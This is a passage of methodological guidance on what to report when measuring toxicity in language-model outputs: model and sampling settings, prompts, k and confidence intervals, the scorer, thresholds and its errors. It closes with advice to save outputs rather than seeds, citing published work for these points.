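- **Model:** the exact version, any system prompt and, for a fine-tuned model, the data, training settings, seed and number of training runs.
- **Prompts:** the full list or a precise way to obtain it, how the tester chose them, and the date of any scores used to sort them into toxic and non-toxic.
- **Sampling:** temperature, top-p and top-k (since truncation can remove outputs altogether), and the length limit.
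- **Calculation:** k, the number of samples drawn for each prompt, the estimator, and a confidence interval that treats prompts as the unit. Any method with a different k needs its own label.
- **Scorer:** its name, version and scoring date, the amount of text it reads, and the threshold. For a judge model, the report should also give its instructions and temperature.
- **Scorer errors:** false-positive and true-positive rates on this model's outputs, with the number of human labels behind them, and the results of any human review of flagged outputs.

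The threshold needs to specify whether a score equal to it counts as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues point out that the RealToxicityPrompts paper defines a toxic output as one scoring 0.5 or more, while its code requires a score above 0.5. This makes almost no difference with Perspective's finely graded scores. With the five-grade judge that Angell and colleagues used, changing "0.75 or more" to "above 0.75" would exclude every answer with the second-highest grade.

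Papers often leave out important test settings. Angell and colleagues give the temperature and number of samples for their main experiment, but not the top-p setting or length limit for the tested models. Another team could reasonably choose different values for these two settings and get a different curve.

Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it each time they add a model. If the scores change, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model and mark or remove any results they cannot update.

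The outputs and their scores are the most useful things to save. Publishing the random seed is a poor substitute, because the same settings do not always reproduce the same text. In The Instability of Safety, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the prompts, even with greedy decoding on the same type of hardware. Researchers can later apply a better scorer, a different threshold or a smaller k to the saved outputs without running the model again. If the outputs are too dangerous to publish, the developer can publish the scores and let an independent reviewer read the text.
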